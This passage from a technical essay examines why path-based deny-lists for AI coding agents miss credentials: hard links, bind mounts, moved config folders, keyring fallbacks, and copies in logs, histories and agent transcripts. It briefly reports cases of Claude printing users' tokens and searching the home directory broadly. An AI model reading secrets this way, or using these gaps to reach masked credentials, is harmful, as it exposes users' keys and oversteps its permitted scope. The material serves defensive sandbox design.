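Hard links are rarer and harder to handle. In Ana's home directory, `dotfiles/aws/credentials` and `old-laptop/aws-keys` both point to inode 7781. Nothing in the inode marks one name as the original. If Ana deletes either name, the file is still available under the other.

Resolving a path therefore cannot reveal the second name. The path `/home/ana/old-laptop/aws-keys` contains no symbolic link, so it resolves to itself. The inode records how many names it has but not where they are, so a program that sees a count of 2 has to search the file system to find the other name with the same inode number.

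A masking mount also fails to cover a file's second name. If Codex masks `dotfiles/aws/credentials`, or the whole `dotfiles/aws` folder, a command can still reach the same inode by opening `old-laptop/aws-keys`, which isn't masked. A path rule in Seatbelt should miss it as well, because the second name is a different path.

Software that checks for symbolic links can still miss hard links. GCVE (2026) includes an advisory about this flaw in ONNX, a widely used format for machine-learning models. ONNX's validation code checked whether a file was a symbolic link, but didn't check its inode or how many names it had. A hard link looks like any regular file, so it passed. According to the advisory, an attacker could use a malicious model to steal secrets from the machine that loaded it.

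Most hard links come from ordinary tools that want to save disk space:

- Backup tools such as rsnapshot can keep a separate folder for each daily snapshot and hard-link the files that have not changed. After thirty days, one unchanged key can have thirty names in the backup. The live file is usually a separate copy, so a rule for `~/.aws` does not cover any of the thirty.
- The JavaScript package manager pnpm keeps a central store of packages and often hard-links the files into each project. These files seldom contain live secrets.
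- Git hard-links its internal object files, where it can, when a developer clones a repository from another folder on the same disk. If someone once committed a key, the object that contains it may then have a name in each clone.

An enforcer could refuse to open any file with more than one name. That would block the second name in Ana's case, but it would also break many projects that use pnpm. Adding the top folder of the backups to the deny-list is less disruptive and covers every snapshot.

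Both names of a hard-linked file must be on the same file system, so a hard link on a USB drive cannot refer to a file on the laptop's disk. On Linux, users cannot make hard links to directories, so a hard link can give one credential file a second name but cannot do the same for the whole `~/.aws` folder. Many programs save a file by writing a new one and moving it into place. The listed name then points to a new inode, and the other name keeps the old contents. If Ana has replaced her access key but not revoked the old one, the other name still gives access to a working key.

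Linux also has a setting, `protected_hardlinks`, that prevents users from making hard links to other people's files unless they can already read and write them. It does little for Ana, because the agent's commands run as Ana and she owns her keys. Bubblewrap helps more, because its mask hides the original file and Linux does not allow hard links between mounts. A sandboxed command therefore has no simple way to give a masked file a new name, but it may still reach the file through a name that existed before the command started.

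### Bind mounts and Windows drives

A bind mount makes an existing folder appear at a second path. An administrator might keep home directories on a large disk, under `/data/home`, and bind-mount Ana's at `/home/ana`. Her credentials are then available at both `/home/ana/.aws` and `/data/home/ana/.aws`.

The earlier clues don't reveal a bind mount, because the path contains no symbolic link to resolve and the number of names recorded in the inode does not change. A mask over `/home/ana/.aws` in bubblewrap's private view leaves the path under `/data` open. An agent program could read the kernel's list of mounts and add a rule for each path to the same folder. Ana can do the same by hand, since a computer seldom has more than a few bind mounts that include home directories.

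Far more developers run into this problem under WSL, which usually mounts the Windows C: drive at `/mnt/c`. Ana's Linux home directory is `/home/ana`, but her Windows home directory is also accessible at `/mnt/c/Users/ana`. A deny rule for `~/.aws` covers only the Linux copy, because `~` stands for `/home/ana`. If she has also signed in to AWS from a Windows terminal, the rule leaves the AWS credentials in her Windows home directory readable.

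Some developers avoid logging in twice by making the Linux `~/.aws` a symbolic link to the Windows folder. Whether Ana's rule protects the files then depends on how the enforcer treats links, as in the table above, and the files are on a different drive from the one she had in mind.

The same folder can also have several spellings. For its permission rules on native Windows, Claude Code converts `C:\Users\ana` to `/c/Users/ana`, so a rule there has to start with `//c/`. Inside WSL, the path starts with `/mnt/c/`, so a rule copied from one environment to the other will match nothing. Anthropic's pattern `//**/.env` needs no drive letter because it matches `.env` files on all drives. A shared network folder such as `\\server\share` can also appear as drive `Z:`.

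On WSL, a Linux command can also start a Windows program, which runs outside bubblewrap's view of the disk, so even a complete set of masks does not restrict it. WSL passes the request to Windows through a Unix socket, a channel for communication between programs on one machine. Anthropic states that Claude Code can block this socket only if the user has installed an optional component, the seccomp filter.

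### Attaching the rule to the file

SELinux, a security system in the Linux kernel, largely ignores file names when it controls access. It stores a label with each file's inode and gives each running process a label too. An administrator sets a policy for which processes may read which kinds of file. If Ana's key has a label that the agent's processes may not read, the kernel stops them from reading it through any of her three paths or through a bind mount.

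Roy traces the idea to W. Earl Boebert and Richard Y. Kain, who assigned each program a "domain" and each file a "type", and listed in a table what each domain may do to each type. The system refuses anything missing from the table, so the table works as an allow-list. SELinux can also move a process to a new domain when it starts a particular program. A policy could therefore let a compiler read a file that the agent may not read, which a list of paths cannot express.

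The main obstacle is administration. Roy points out that an ordinary user cannot load such a policy into the kernel, and that a container does not help because it shares its host's kernel. Someone with administrator rights has to write the policy, label the files and keep both up to date. SELinux also runs only on Linux, so a team that uses Macs needs something else for those machines.

Labels also do not follow a file's contents. If Ana copies her credentials to another folder, the copy is a new inode and usually takes its label from the destination, so the agent may be able to read it. If she moves the file within the same file system, it keeps its inode and its label. When a program saves a file by replacing it, the label may be lost, but a path rule still applies because the new file has the same path.

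Windows file permissions, which Codex uses to block paths on native Windows, work much like labels. A denial is attached to the file, so it applies under every hard-linked name, but a copy in another folder normally takes that folder's permissions. Codex can set these denials without a separate security policy, so Windows users get some of the benefit of labels with much less effort.

None of these systems can detect on its own that a file contains a secret. SELinux administrators usually assign labels with a list of path patterns, such as one for everything in `.ssh`. If a new tool saves a token in a folder without its own pattern, the token gets the general label for files in the home directory, which the agent probably needs to read to do its work. Labels solve the problem of one file having several names, but someone still has to know where the sensitive files are.

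## Credential locations that differ between users and machines

The paths in a published deny-list are usually right for a machine with default settings. But a developer can move most credential files with an environment variable, and some tools choose between an encrypted store and a plain file depending on the machine. The same credential may therefore be at a listed path on one laptop and an unlisted path on another.

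### The XDG directories

The main convention for where Linux programs keep a user's files is the *XDG Base Directory Specification* (Bastian, Karlitskaya et al., 2021), a standard from freedesktop.org, which coordinates Linux desktop software. The specification defines a folder for each kind of file and an environment variable that changes the folder's location.

| Kind of file | Variable | Default |
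|---|---|---|
| configuration | `XDG_CONFIG_HOME` | `~/.config` |
| data worth keeping | `XDG_DATA_HOME` | `~/.local/share` |
| state, such as logs and histories | `XDG_STATE_HOME` | `~/.local/state` |
| cache | `XDG_CACHE_HOME` | `~/.cache` |
| runtime files that last until logout | `XDG_RUNTIME_DIR` | none, but usually `/run/user/` plus the user's ID number |

A program should use the default if one of the first four variables is unset or empty, and it should ignore any value that is not an absolute path. ArchWiki's volunteer-maintained page *XDG Base Directory* notes that the system sets only `XDG_RUNTIME_DIR` by default. Users have to set the others themselves, so a rule for a folder inside `~/.config` probably works for most people.

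The deny rule for `~/.config/gh` fails for Ben, a colleague of Ana's who has set `XDG_CONFIG_HOME` to `/home/ben/settings`. When GitHub's command-line tool, `gh`, saves his token in a file, it uses `/home/ben/settings/gh/hosts.yml`. The rule still expands correctly to `/home/ben/.config/gh`, but the token isn't there. `gh` works normally and Ben sees no error.

A program may also keep its secrets in a different XDG folder from the one a deny-list's author expects. Bitwarden's command-line password manager stores its vault data in the configuration folder, although ArchWiki classifies it as data. Podman, an alternative to Docker, normally saves registry logins on Linux in the runtime folder, which is outside the home directory. For GnuPG and Microsoft's Azure tool, ArchWiki suggests settings that move their files to the data folder. A user who follows the GnuPG suggestion has private keys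 in `~/.local/share/gnupg`, which deny-list entries for `~/.gnupg` and `~/.config` do not cover.

Many programs ignore the standard. ArchWiki lists OpenSSH and Terraform among those with a hardcoded folder, and reports that OpenSSH's developers will not change `~/.ssh`, which many other SSH programs expect to find. That folder is easy to put on a deny-list because it is in the same place on nearly every machine. The wiki's lists are only a guide because, according to a notice on the page, some programs have gained support for the standard since volunteers sorted them.

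Credential locations also vary by operating system. On Windows, Google Cloud's command-line tool stores credentials under `%APPDATA%\gcloud`, so the entry `~/.config/gcloud/` copied from a Linux deny-list matches nothing.

### Variables that move one program's files

An override variable sets a non-default location for a single program's files. If a program supports both an override variable and an XDG variable, the override normally takes precedence, as ArchWiki notes for Bitwarden's tool. The table lists nine override variables that matter for coding agents.

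| Variable | Default location | What the variable names | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| `AWS_SHARED_CREDENTIALS_FILE` | `~/.aws/credentials` | a file | ArchWiki |
| `KUBECONFIG` | `~/.kube/config` | one or more files | ArchWiki |
| `DOCKER_CONFIG` | `~/.docker` | a folder | ArchWiki |
| `GNUPGHOME` | `~/.gnupg` | a folder | ArchWiki |
| `CLOUDSDK_CONFIG` | `~/.config/gcloud` | a folder | confirm in the tool's help |
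| `GH_CONFIG_DIR` | `~/.config/gh` | a folder | location: Anthropic; confirm the variable in the tool's help |
| `NPM_CONFIG_USERCONFIG` | `~/.npmrc` | a file | ArchWiki |
| `CLAUDE_CONFIG_DIR` | `~/.claude` | a folder | ArchWiki, Anthropic |
| `CODEX_HOME` | `~/.codex` | a folder | ArchWiki, OpenAI's *Authentication* |

ArchWiki has no entry for `CLOUDSDK_CONFIG` or `GH_CONFIG_DIR`, so readers should check those two before they build a rule on them.

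Five of the six entries in Kryvych's list, all except the one for SSH keys, name something that one of these variables can move. If a user has moved all five, those entries will look familiar in the settings file but protect nothing.

When an environment variable moves credentials, the deny-list rules required depend on whether it moves a folder or a file. `DOCKER_CONFIG` moves the whole Docker folder, so one rule for the new folder is enough. `AWS_SHARED_CREDENTIALS_FILE` moves one file and leaves the rest of `~/.aws` where it was, so the deny-list needs a rule for the new file as well as the old rule for the folder. `KUBECONFIG` can hold several paths separated by colons, and each needs its own rule.

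Many other tools have such variables. ArchWiki lists `PGPASSFILE` for the PostgreSQL database's password file and `CARGO_HOME` for Cargo, the Rust language's package manager. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In one of them, Claude displayed the full contents of `~/.netrc`, `~/.npmrc` and `~/.cargo/credentials.toml` in a conversation, exposing at least eight tokens and passwords. Of these three files, the six-entry list contains only `~/.npmrc`, and a user who has set `CARGO_HOME` would keep Cargo's credentials file somewhere else.

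### Git's two credential files

Git can save passwords and tokens in a plain text file through a feature called the credential store. ArchWiki lists two places for this file: `~/.git-credentials`, and `git/credentials` inside the XDG configuration folder. Both are valid in current versions of Git, and the choice between them depends on which files already exist:

1. When Git needs a password, it looks in both files.
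2. When Git saves a new one, it writes to `~/.git-credentials` if that file exists.
3. If only the XDG file exists, Git writes there instead.
4. If neither exists, Git creates `~/.git-credentials`.

Two developers with the same version of Git and no override variables can keep the same token in different places because one of them created an empty file. A user can also have live tokens in both places. Neither of Kryvych's lists includes either location. The ten folders that Codex withholds on Windows include `.config`, which covers the XDG file in its default location, but they don't include `.git-credentials`.

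The openSUSE project's build tool, `osc`, has a settings file that can hold a password. According to ArchWiki, `osc` also uses the old location, `~/.oscrc`, if that file exists and the XDG location otherwise. A deny-list author who knows a program well can list both locations, and the extra entry usually does no harm on a machine that doesn't need it.

### When the system keyring is missing

A keyring is an encrypted password store that comes with the operating system or desktop. Codex can use Keychain on macOS, Credential Manager on Windows and Secret Service on Linux (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Authentication*). If a tool keeps its token in a keyring, there is no plain credential file for a deny-list to block. But many tools save the token in a plain file when the keyring is unavailable, so S, the set of files with live secrets, depends on the state of the machine.

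Codex has a setting that controls where it stores the user's login. With `keyring`, it uses the system's credential store, and with `file`, it saves the login in plain text in `auth.json` under `CODEX_HOME`. With `auto`, it prefers the keyring and falls back to the file. Chen (2025) added this fallback to *codex-rs* in October 2025. Two machines both set to `auto` can therefore store the login in different places, because a laptop may have a working keyring while a minimal server often has none.

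Codex keeps its logins for MCP servers separately, with the same choice of stores. The plain file is `.credentials.json`, also under `CODEX_HOME`. According to a comment in the code change *[MCP] Add the ability to explicitly specify a credentials store*, "other applications running as the same user" can read it. By default, these include the agent's sandboxed commands. An entry for `auth.json` alone would not cover this file, so denying the whole folder is safer.

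The fallback can happen without the user noticing. In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, a Codex user describes a keyring failure after which Codex silently stored credentials in a plain text file, possibly one that every account on the machine could read. The user also mentions stale secrets left on the disk. The study summarizes the report in one line, without a version number or a cause, and a single report does not show how often the problem occurs. Codex's own documentation and code do describe the fallback itself.

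A slow keyring can have the same effect. In a change to the command-line tool of the data company Databricks, simonfaltum (2026) explains that the tool tested the keyring by asking the user to unlock it, then gave up after three seconds. If the user took longer to type the password, the tool saved the whole login in plain text, even if the user then unlocked the keyring. The location of a Databricks token could therefore depend on typing speed until the change, which treats a timeout differently from other errors.

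Tools often store credentials in a file when they can't use the system keyring. The payment company Stripe's command-line tool prefers the keyring and otherwise writes plain text, according to documentation on the Go package index pkg.go.dev. A small library on the same site, *keyring* (2026), writes an obfuscated file when it finds no keychain, and its documentation says keychains are commonly missing in containers and WSL. The documentation also says the file's real protection is its permissions, but these do not keep out the agent's commands.

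Grafana, which makes monitoring software, designed its `gcx` tool more cautiously. The tool stores credentials in plain text only if the user turns the keychain off, and an invalid value in the environment variable for this setting leaves the keychain on. Someone writing a deny-list can at least check the settings to see whether to expect a plain-text file. However, a login may fail on a server without a keychain until the user changes the setting.

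Build servers often store credentials in a plain file on purpose. OpenAI's sample job, for example, writes a Codex login to `auth.json` in the folder set by `CODEX_HOME` and leaves the refreshed file on disk for the next run. A team that tested its deny-list only on laptops with working keyrings would have had no reason to include that path. Adding that path to the deny-list on every machine is easy, and the Codex program can still read its own login because it runs outside the sandbox.

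### Names and places that users invent

Users choose the names and locations of some credential files, such as SSH keys. The standard key generator suggests names like `id_ed25519` but accepts any name, and developers with several keys often pick descriptive ones. The deny-list entry `~/.ssh/id_*` does not match a key called `~/.ssh/github_work`. It also does not match `prod-server.pem`, the sort of key file that a cloud provider offers as a download when a customer creates a server. Denying the whole `~/.ssh` folder covers `github_work`, but it covers `prod-server.pem` only if the user has moved that file there from the downloads folder.

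Google Cloud's service accounts, which are logins for programs, raise the same difficulty. A developer can create a key for one in the web console, and the browser downloads it as a JSON file with a name based on the project. The developer might leave the file in `~/Downloads` or move it to `~/keys`, the project folder or a shared drive. Programs find it through a path in a settings file or an environment variable, so it can be stored anywhere. No published list can include the file's path in advance, and a pattern such as `**/*.json` would block thousands of harmless files that a JavaScript project needs.

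Careful users sometimes keep keys on an encrypted volume or a USB drive. When the user unlocks an encrypted volume, the operating system shows the decrypted files at a path such as `/media/ana/vault` on Linux or `/Volumes/vault` on a Mac, and an agent's command can read them like any others. The user has to list that path, because a rule for the encrypted container protects only data that is unreadable anyway. According to Anthropic, the Claude Code setting that blocks reads outside the working folders also covers mounted volumes, so a user who turns it on does not have to list each drive.

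A user may have credentials in more than one account on a machine. If Ana also has an administrator account and has made some of its files readable to her everyday account, an entry for `~/.aws` does not cover the `.aws` directory in the administrator account's home. A user may also have several logins for the same service. If Ana keeps her work login for Codex separate by setting `CODEX_HOME` to `~/.codex-work`, an entry for `~/.codex` covers only her personal login.

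An unusual name does little to hide a file from an agent. Zhong and colleagues list a report in which Claude Code ran broad searches across the home directory instead of checking the obvious settings path. Such a search can find `~/keys/shop-prod.json` by accident.

### The six-entry list on two machines

Clara and Ben are hypothetical developers at the same company, with logins for the same eight services. Clara uses a Mac with almost everything at its default. Ben works over SSH on a Linux machine without a keyring. He has set `XDG_CONFIG_HOME` to `/home/ben/settings` and followed ArchWiki's suggestions for AWS, Kubernetes and Docker. Both have set Codex to `auto` and pasted Kryvych's six entries into their settings.

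| Login | Clara's file | Blocked | Ben's file | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | `~/.aws/credentials` | yes | `~/settings/aws/credentials` | no |
| SSH key | `~/.ssh/id_ed25519` | yes | `~/.ssh/github_work` | no |
| Kubernetes | `~/.kube/config` | yes | `~/settings/kube` | no |
| Docker registry | none, in the keyring | – | `~/settings/docker/config.json` | no |
| npm | `~/.npmrc` | yes | `~/.npmrc` | yes |
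| GitHub (`gh`) | none, in the keyring | – | `~/settings/gh/hosts.yml` | no |
| Codex | none, in the keyring | – | `~/.codex/auth.json` | no |
| Google service account | `~/Downloads/shop-prod.json` | no | `/mnt/vault/shop-prod.json` | no |

Clara has five files with live secrets and the list blocks four, so her coverage is 80%. Ben has eight and the list blocks one, so his coverage is 12.5%. Clara's keyring also keeps three of her logins out of plain files, which the percentage does not reflect.

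Kryvych's longer list of thirteen entries changes little. Clara's coverage stays at 80%. Ben's rises to 25%, because the longer list names the whole `~/.ssh` folder. The list also includes `~/.config/gh/`, but his token is in `~/settings/gh`.

Ben is a deliberately difficult example, and most developers are probably closer to Clara. But he did nothing unusual when he followed a popular wiki, gave a key a descriptive name and stored another on an encrypted volume, which many people would call good practice. If the company tests the list on Clara's machine and then gives it to everyone, it will have no sign that the list protects almost nothing on Ben's.

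### Reading the variables at startup

When it starts, the agent program could check each override variable it knows and add the path it finds to the deny-list. It should keep the default path too, because changing a variable does not delete the old file. For `XDG_CONFIG_HOME`, it would have to deny individual programs' subfolders, such as `gh`, because denying the whole folder would also hide harmless settings that Git and other tools need.

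Claude Code's sandbox already blocks writes to most of `~/.claude`, or of the folder that `CLAUDE_CONFIG_DIR` names if it is set, including the file where Claude Code can store its login. This protection covers only writes, so a rule to block reads still has to name the right folder.

With the six-entry list, reading the variables would increase Ben's blocked files from one to four out of eight, adding those for AWS, Kubernetes and Docker. With the thirteen-entry list, it would increase them to six. The two files still unblocked would be the Codex login, which neither list includes, and the Google key on the encrypted volume.

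These figures assume that the agent program can read Ben's variables. A script's changes to its environment do not affect the program that started it, so if Ben sets `KUBECONFIG` only inside a deployment script, the agent program cannot read the value, and the thirteen-entry figure drops to five. The agent program may also start without his variables if he sets them in a shell startup file but opens the agent from a desktop icon. If he has removed a variable, the environment no longer contains the path to its credential file, although the file may still be there.

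Users can also give a path on the command line. `ssh -i` takes a key file, `kubectl --kubeconfig` takes a cluster login, and GnuPG has a `--homedir` option. Grafana's `gcx --config` takes a settings file for one command. An agent program could search each command's text for such options, but it would miss the ones inside scripts.

Other tools record the location in a settings file. According to ArchWiki, the password manager gopass reads the variable `PASSWORD_STORE_DIR` only when the user first sets it up, and afterward takes the location from its own settings. SSH's `config` file can point to a key anywhere on the disk. For some programs, running the tool's own command is more reliable than reading the environment. For example, `npm config get userconfig` prints the path of npm's user settings file, and `gpgconf --list-dirs` prints GnuPG's folders. An agent program could run such commands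 before it builds the sandbox, but each tool needs a different command, and many tools have none.

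## Copies of secrets in logs, histories, caches and backups

A deny rule that names the right path still protects only the file at that path. In ordinary work, shells, editors, build tools and the agent itself copy secrets into other files. Unlike a link, a copy has its own inode, so a mask or label on the original does not affect it. Each file that holds a copy of a live secret adds to S, but most published deny-lists name only the secrets' original locations.

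### One token in eight files

Suppose Ana logs in to npm on her Linux laptop, and npm saves a token in `~/.npmrc`. A few weeks later, the same token is in eight files.

| File | What wrote it | How long it usually lasts |
|---|---|---|
| `~/.npmrc` | npm, at login | until Ana logs out |
| `~/.bash_history` | the Bash shell, after Ana typed the token into a command | until newer commands push it out |
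| `~/shop/.env` | Ana, for a release script | until she deletes it |
| `~/shop/logs/release.log` | the release script, with debug logging on | until someone deletes the log |
| `~/shop/terraform.tfstate` | Terraform, which passes the token to a build server | as long as Terraform manages that setting |
| a file in `~/.config/Code/User/History` | the editor VS Code, when Ana saved `.env` | up to 50 later saves of `.env` |
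| a file in `~/.claude/projects` | Claude Code, after a command printed the token | 30 days by default |
| `/media/ana/backup/.npmrc` | a nightly backup | depends on the backup schedule |

The six-entry list blocks only `~/.npmrc`, one of the eight files, and Kryvych's thirteen-entry list also blocks at most one.

Bash writes an interactive session's commands to `~/.bash_history` when the session ends. The file keeps up to 500 lines unless the user or the Linux distribution changes the limit, so a token typed in a command can stay there for years if the user rarely uses the terminal. Commands that an agent runs don't normally reach this file, because shells save history only for interactive sessions.

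Debug logs are riskier. Programs usually authenticate to a web service by sending a token in a request header, a line of metadata at the start of the request. With debug logging on, many programs print the whole request, including the header. Developers turn on debug logging when something is broken, which is also when they are likely to ask an agent to read the log.

Terraform creates servers and other cloud resources from a written description, and its state file records their settings, which can include passwords, in plain text. If a value is marked as sensitive, Terraform hides it on the screen but still writes it to that file. Terraform also keeps the previous version of the state in `terraform.tfstate.backup`, so a password can remain there after someone removes it from the current state.

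A pattern that covers a file can miss the copies that editors make of it. VS Code's local history gives each saved version a generated name, which a rule for `.env` files does not match. The editor Vim keeps unsaved changes to `.env` in a swap file called `.env.swp`, which `**/*.env` does not match either. Vim deletes the swap file when it closes normally but leaves it behind after a crash.

A crash dump is a copy of a program's memory at the moment it failed, including any passwords it held. Many Linux systems store these dumps in `/var/lib/systemd/coredump` and delete them after some days or weeks. Claude Code's `/heapdump` command can write a similar file. Anthropic warns that the file contains the full conversation and any credentials the process held, and that it is not deleted automatically.

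A backup on an external drive holds another copy of all of this outside the home directory, and it may keep a log or history file long after Ana has deleted it from the laptop.

Developers also copy secrets by hand, sometimes when following instructions. Setup guides for MCP servers often have the reader put an API key directly in a configuration file, according to *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), an annual report by GitGuardian, which sells secret detection. GitGuardian found 24,008 unique secrets in such files on public GitHub in 2025, of which 2,117 were valid.

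### Token caches next to a listed file

The six-entry list blocks `~/.aws/credentials`, the usual place for long-lived AWS keys. If Ana's company uses single sign-on, she runs `aws sso login` instead, and the AWS command-line tool saves an access token in `~/.aws/sso/cache`. The tool can also save temporary keys in `~/.aws/cli/cache` when she works under a particular role. The list blocks neither folder. On a machine that uses only single sign-on, the `credentials` file may not exist, in which case the AWS entry blocks nothing.

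These tokens expire, and role keys commonly last one hour and at most twelve. But the single sign-on cache may also contain a refresh token, which the tool exchanges for new access tokens until the session ends. An administrator can let a session last for weeks.

The list has the same gap for Kubernetes. It includes `~/.kube/config`, but some login helpers keep their tokens in `~/.kube/cache`. Kryvych's longer list covers both cases because it includes the whole `~/.aws` and `~/.kube` folders.

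Denying those folders also stops AWS and Kubernetes commands from working inside the sandbox, because they need the settings and tokens stored there. Ana could deny only the credential file and the two AWS caches, but the `aws` tool still couldn't log in. She has to decide whether the agent should use AWS with her login at all.

### The agent's own records

The canary in Soldani's exercise ended up in Claude Code's session transcript, and a real secret would too. Anthropic explains in documentation from November 2026 that Claude Code writes anything that passes through a tool to this plaintext file, including file contents, command output and pasted text. If Claude reads a `.env` file on Monday and Ana blocks `.env` that evening, the values are still in the transcript on Tuesday. Only file permissions protect the transcript, and they don't stop commands that run as Ana from reading it.

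Codex keeps similar records. *Codex CLI Session Lifecycle* (Vaughan, 2026) describes session files that contain the complete conversation, including each tool call and its output. OpenAI's sample configuration shows a storage limit of 12,000 tokens per tool output (a token is a piece of text about as long as a short word). This limit shortens long build logs, but a typical credential file is well under it and would be stored in full.

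| Record | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| full transcripts | `~/.claude/projects/` | `~/.codex/sessions/`, sorted by date |
| prompt history | `~/.claude/history.jsonl` | `~/.codex/history.jsonl` |
| debug logs | `~/.claude/debug/` | `~/.codex/log/` |
| shell snapshots | `~/.claude/shell-snapshots/` | on by default |
| removal of transcripts | automatic after 30 days, with exceptions | by the user, with `codex delete` |

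All these folders move if the user sets `CLAUDE_CONFIG_DIR` or `CODEX_HOME`. Codex's log folder also has its own setting, `log_dir`. According to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*, setting `log_dir` explicitly turns on an extra plaintext log, even if the user only wanted to move the folder.

A shell snapshot is a saved copy of the user's shell environment, which lets the agent run commands without loading the startup files each time. If a startup file sets an API key, the snapshot may contain the key too. Claude Code also saves versions of the files it edits so that users can undo its changes, so editing a `.env` file can create another copy of it.

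Claude Code does not always delete transcripts after 30 days. Transcripts from sessions in the Claude Desktop app have no age limit by default in current versions. The cleanup does not run in sessions started with `--bare`, and it pauses if Claude Code cannot determine the retention period, for example because a settings file is damaged. Users can also lengthen the period. The developer Simon Willison (2025), who wanted to keep his 379 MB of transcripts, called the automatic deletion "a nasty default behavior" and published a setting that postpones it for 274 years. This setting also preserves any live secrets in the transcripts.

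If users set a size limit for Codex's `history.jsonl`, Codex drops the oldest entries when the file exceeds it, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*. Archiving a session moves its transcript to a folder for archived sessions instead of deleting it, according to Aident AI's *Codex Session JSONL Filling Your Disk?*, a vendor's guide tested in July 2026. A deny rule for `~/.codex/sessions` would then no longer cover the transcript.

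Neither `~/.claude` nor `~/.codex` appears in Kryvych's two lists or among the ten folders that Codex withholds on Windows. A developer who uses both Claude Code and Codex needs rules for both folders in both programs, because a command from either agent can read the other's transcripts. GitHub's Copilot CLI stores sessions in a third folder, `~/.copilot/session-state`, and GitHub tells users to delete old ones by hand.

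Blocking sandboxed commands from `~/.claude/projects` causes little disruption, because Claude Code itself runs outside the sandbox and can still open its transcripts. Blocking all of `~/.claude` is riskier because it could stop commands from loading their shell snapshot or running scripts the user installed there.

Even that wider rule would miss Claude Code's scratchpad, a temporary folder for drafts, helper scripts and intermediate results. On Linux it is under `/tmp/claude-` followed by the user's ID number. Commands have to read the scratchpad, so denying access to it isn't practical.

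Some copies are stored off the laptop, where its rules don't apply. OpenAI's *How to archive and delete Codex chats in the ChatGPT app* states that a signed-in user's chats stay in the account until the user deletes them. OpenAI then removes them from its systems within 30 days, with some exceptions.

### What a mass theft revealed about copies

The best evidence on how often secrets are duplicated comes from Shai-Hulud 2.0, malware that spread through npm on November 24, 2025, and infected 754 packages within two days. When a developer or build server installed one of these packages, the malware collected environment variables, searched the disk for secrets, and published what it found in public GitHub repositories.

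GitGuardian analyzed 20,649 of those repositories. The malware's own scan had produced 8.3 million results, but many were false positives, including strings from one of the malware's own components. GitGuardian processed the data again with its own detection software and reported:

- 294,842 occurrences of secrets
- 33,185 unique secrets
- 3,760 unique secrets that were still valid when GitGuardian checked them
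- about eight different locations, on average, for each live secret

The 33,185 secrets, live or not, occurred 294,842 times, an average of 8.9 occurrences each. The Hacker News' *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) lists `.env` files, shell history, editor settings, cached tokens and build output as the kinds of places that hold them. Most of these are missing from the six-entry list.

GitGuardian sells software that finds such secrets, so it benefits commercially from large numbers. In its November post, it estimated that about 20% of the machines were GitHub runners, the servers that build and test code for GitHub projects. Its annual report later counted 6,943 machines and classed 59% as build runners. Both percentages can be right, since the second includes runners of any kind, but it leaves only about 2,850 machines that could have been someone's workstation.

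The malware's publishing method also increased the duplication. It needed a valid GitHub token to publish a victim's secrets, and if the victim had none, it took one from an earlier victim's repository. Every repository therefore contained at least one such token, and the same token could appear in many of them.

At eight locations each, the 3,760 live secrets would account for about 30,000 occurrences. If each of the 20,649 repositories contributed one occurrence of a live GitHub token, those would make up about two-thirds of the total, and the rest would average about 2.5 per secret. That assumption is extreme, because the owners had apparently revoked many credentials before GitGuardian checked them, but the average for one laptop could still be well below eight.

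GitGuardian's full annual report states that the eight locations were "on the same machine", a claim absent from the November post, but gives no calculation for it. The report also describes its figures as conservative because the malware did not reach agents' memory folders or editor caches, so a developer's laptop may hold uncounted copies.

A chart in GitGuardian's web summary shows that 3,869 of the 6,943 machines held ten secrets or fewer, while 405 held more than a hundred. By these counts, 44% held more than ten, but the full report puts that share at about 30%.

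These counts probably include duplicates, though. Even if every machine had only the minimum for its group in the chart, the total would be about 125,000, nearly four times the number of unique secrets. The duplicates must be repeated copies on one machine, secrets that turned up on several machines, or both.

Eight copies on one laptop is therefore plausible, but it is not a measured average. A single extra copy in a log would be enough to defeat a deny-list that names only the credential file.

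### The chance of blocking all eight

Suppose a secret does have eight copies, and a list blocks each one with probability 0.9. If the copies are independent, the chance that the list blocks all of them is:

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

So a list that blocks 90% of copies on average would still leave this secret readable somewhere 57% of the time.

Copies are unlikely to be blocked independently, because one rule often covers several of them. Suppose four of the eight are in the project's log folder, three are in `~/.claude/projects`, and one is in `~/.npmrc`. Three rules would then cover all eight. If each rule is independently present with probability 0.9, the chance of blocking every copy is 0.9³, or about 0.73, compared with 0.43 for eight independent copies. If a single rule covered all eight, the chance would be 0.9.

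Giving every copy the same probability is much less realistic. Almost every published list includes `~/.npmrc` or something like it, but few include shell histories, and hardly any author can know about a log file in Ana's project. If the chance of being blocked is 0.99 for the credential file and 0.5 for each of the other seven copies, and the copies are independent, the chance of blocking all eight is below 1%. Clustering would raise that chance too, but not if the author never thought of logs.

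### What each remedy breaks

Short-lived tokens make old copies harmless without anyone having to find them. If a command prints a one-hour token and Claude Code keeps the transcript for 30 days, the copy in the transcript works for at most the first hour. But a long job can fail when its token expires, and some services offer only long-lived keys. Short lifetimes also do little against a malicious install script, which can use a token within seconds. And the login tool needs a longer-lived credential to obtain new tokens, so Ana still has to protect the cache that holds it.

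Redaction removes a secret before the program writes the log. It works well when the program knows which value is secret or the value has a recognizable format, but it can miss a password someone made up, because that looks like any other text. Redaction can also hide the cause of a problem, such as a script sending the wrong token. Printing the token's last four characters usually solves that.

Logs that leave out one sensitive field may still include another. Codex can send activity records to a monitoring service, though this is off by default. According to OpenAI's documentation, these records omit the text of the user's prompts unless the user opts in, but they include a snippet of each tool's output. If Ana turned the feature on, a token printed by a command could end up on the monitoring server.

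Codex also has a setting that removes environment variables with KEY, SECRET or TOKEN in their names before a command starts, so a command that lists its environment prints fewer secrets. A command that needs one of those variables will fail until Ana makes an exception.

Cleaning up histories limits how long copies of secrets remain in them, including copies of secrets that Ana has forgotten. In Claude Code, she can reduce the 30-day retention period to as little as one day, or set `CLAUDE_CODE_SKIP_PROMPT_HISTORY` to stop it from writing transcripts. In Codex, the `--ephemeral` option prevents a session file from being saved, according to *Codex CLI Rollout Files* (Vaughan, 2026). A separate setting turns off the saved history. Many shells can also keep a command out of their history if Ana remembers to start it with a space.

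The drawback is that she can no longer resume an old session or check what the agent did. Vaughan recommends using session files as an audit trail, which is useful after an agent has deleted something important. Aident AI advises against deleting the Codex sessions folder in bulk, because Codex may then list conversations it cannot open.

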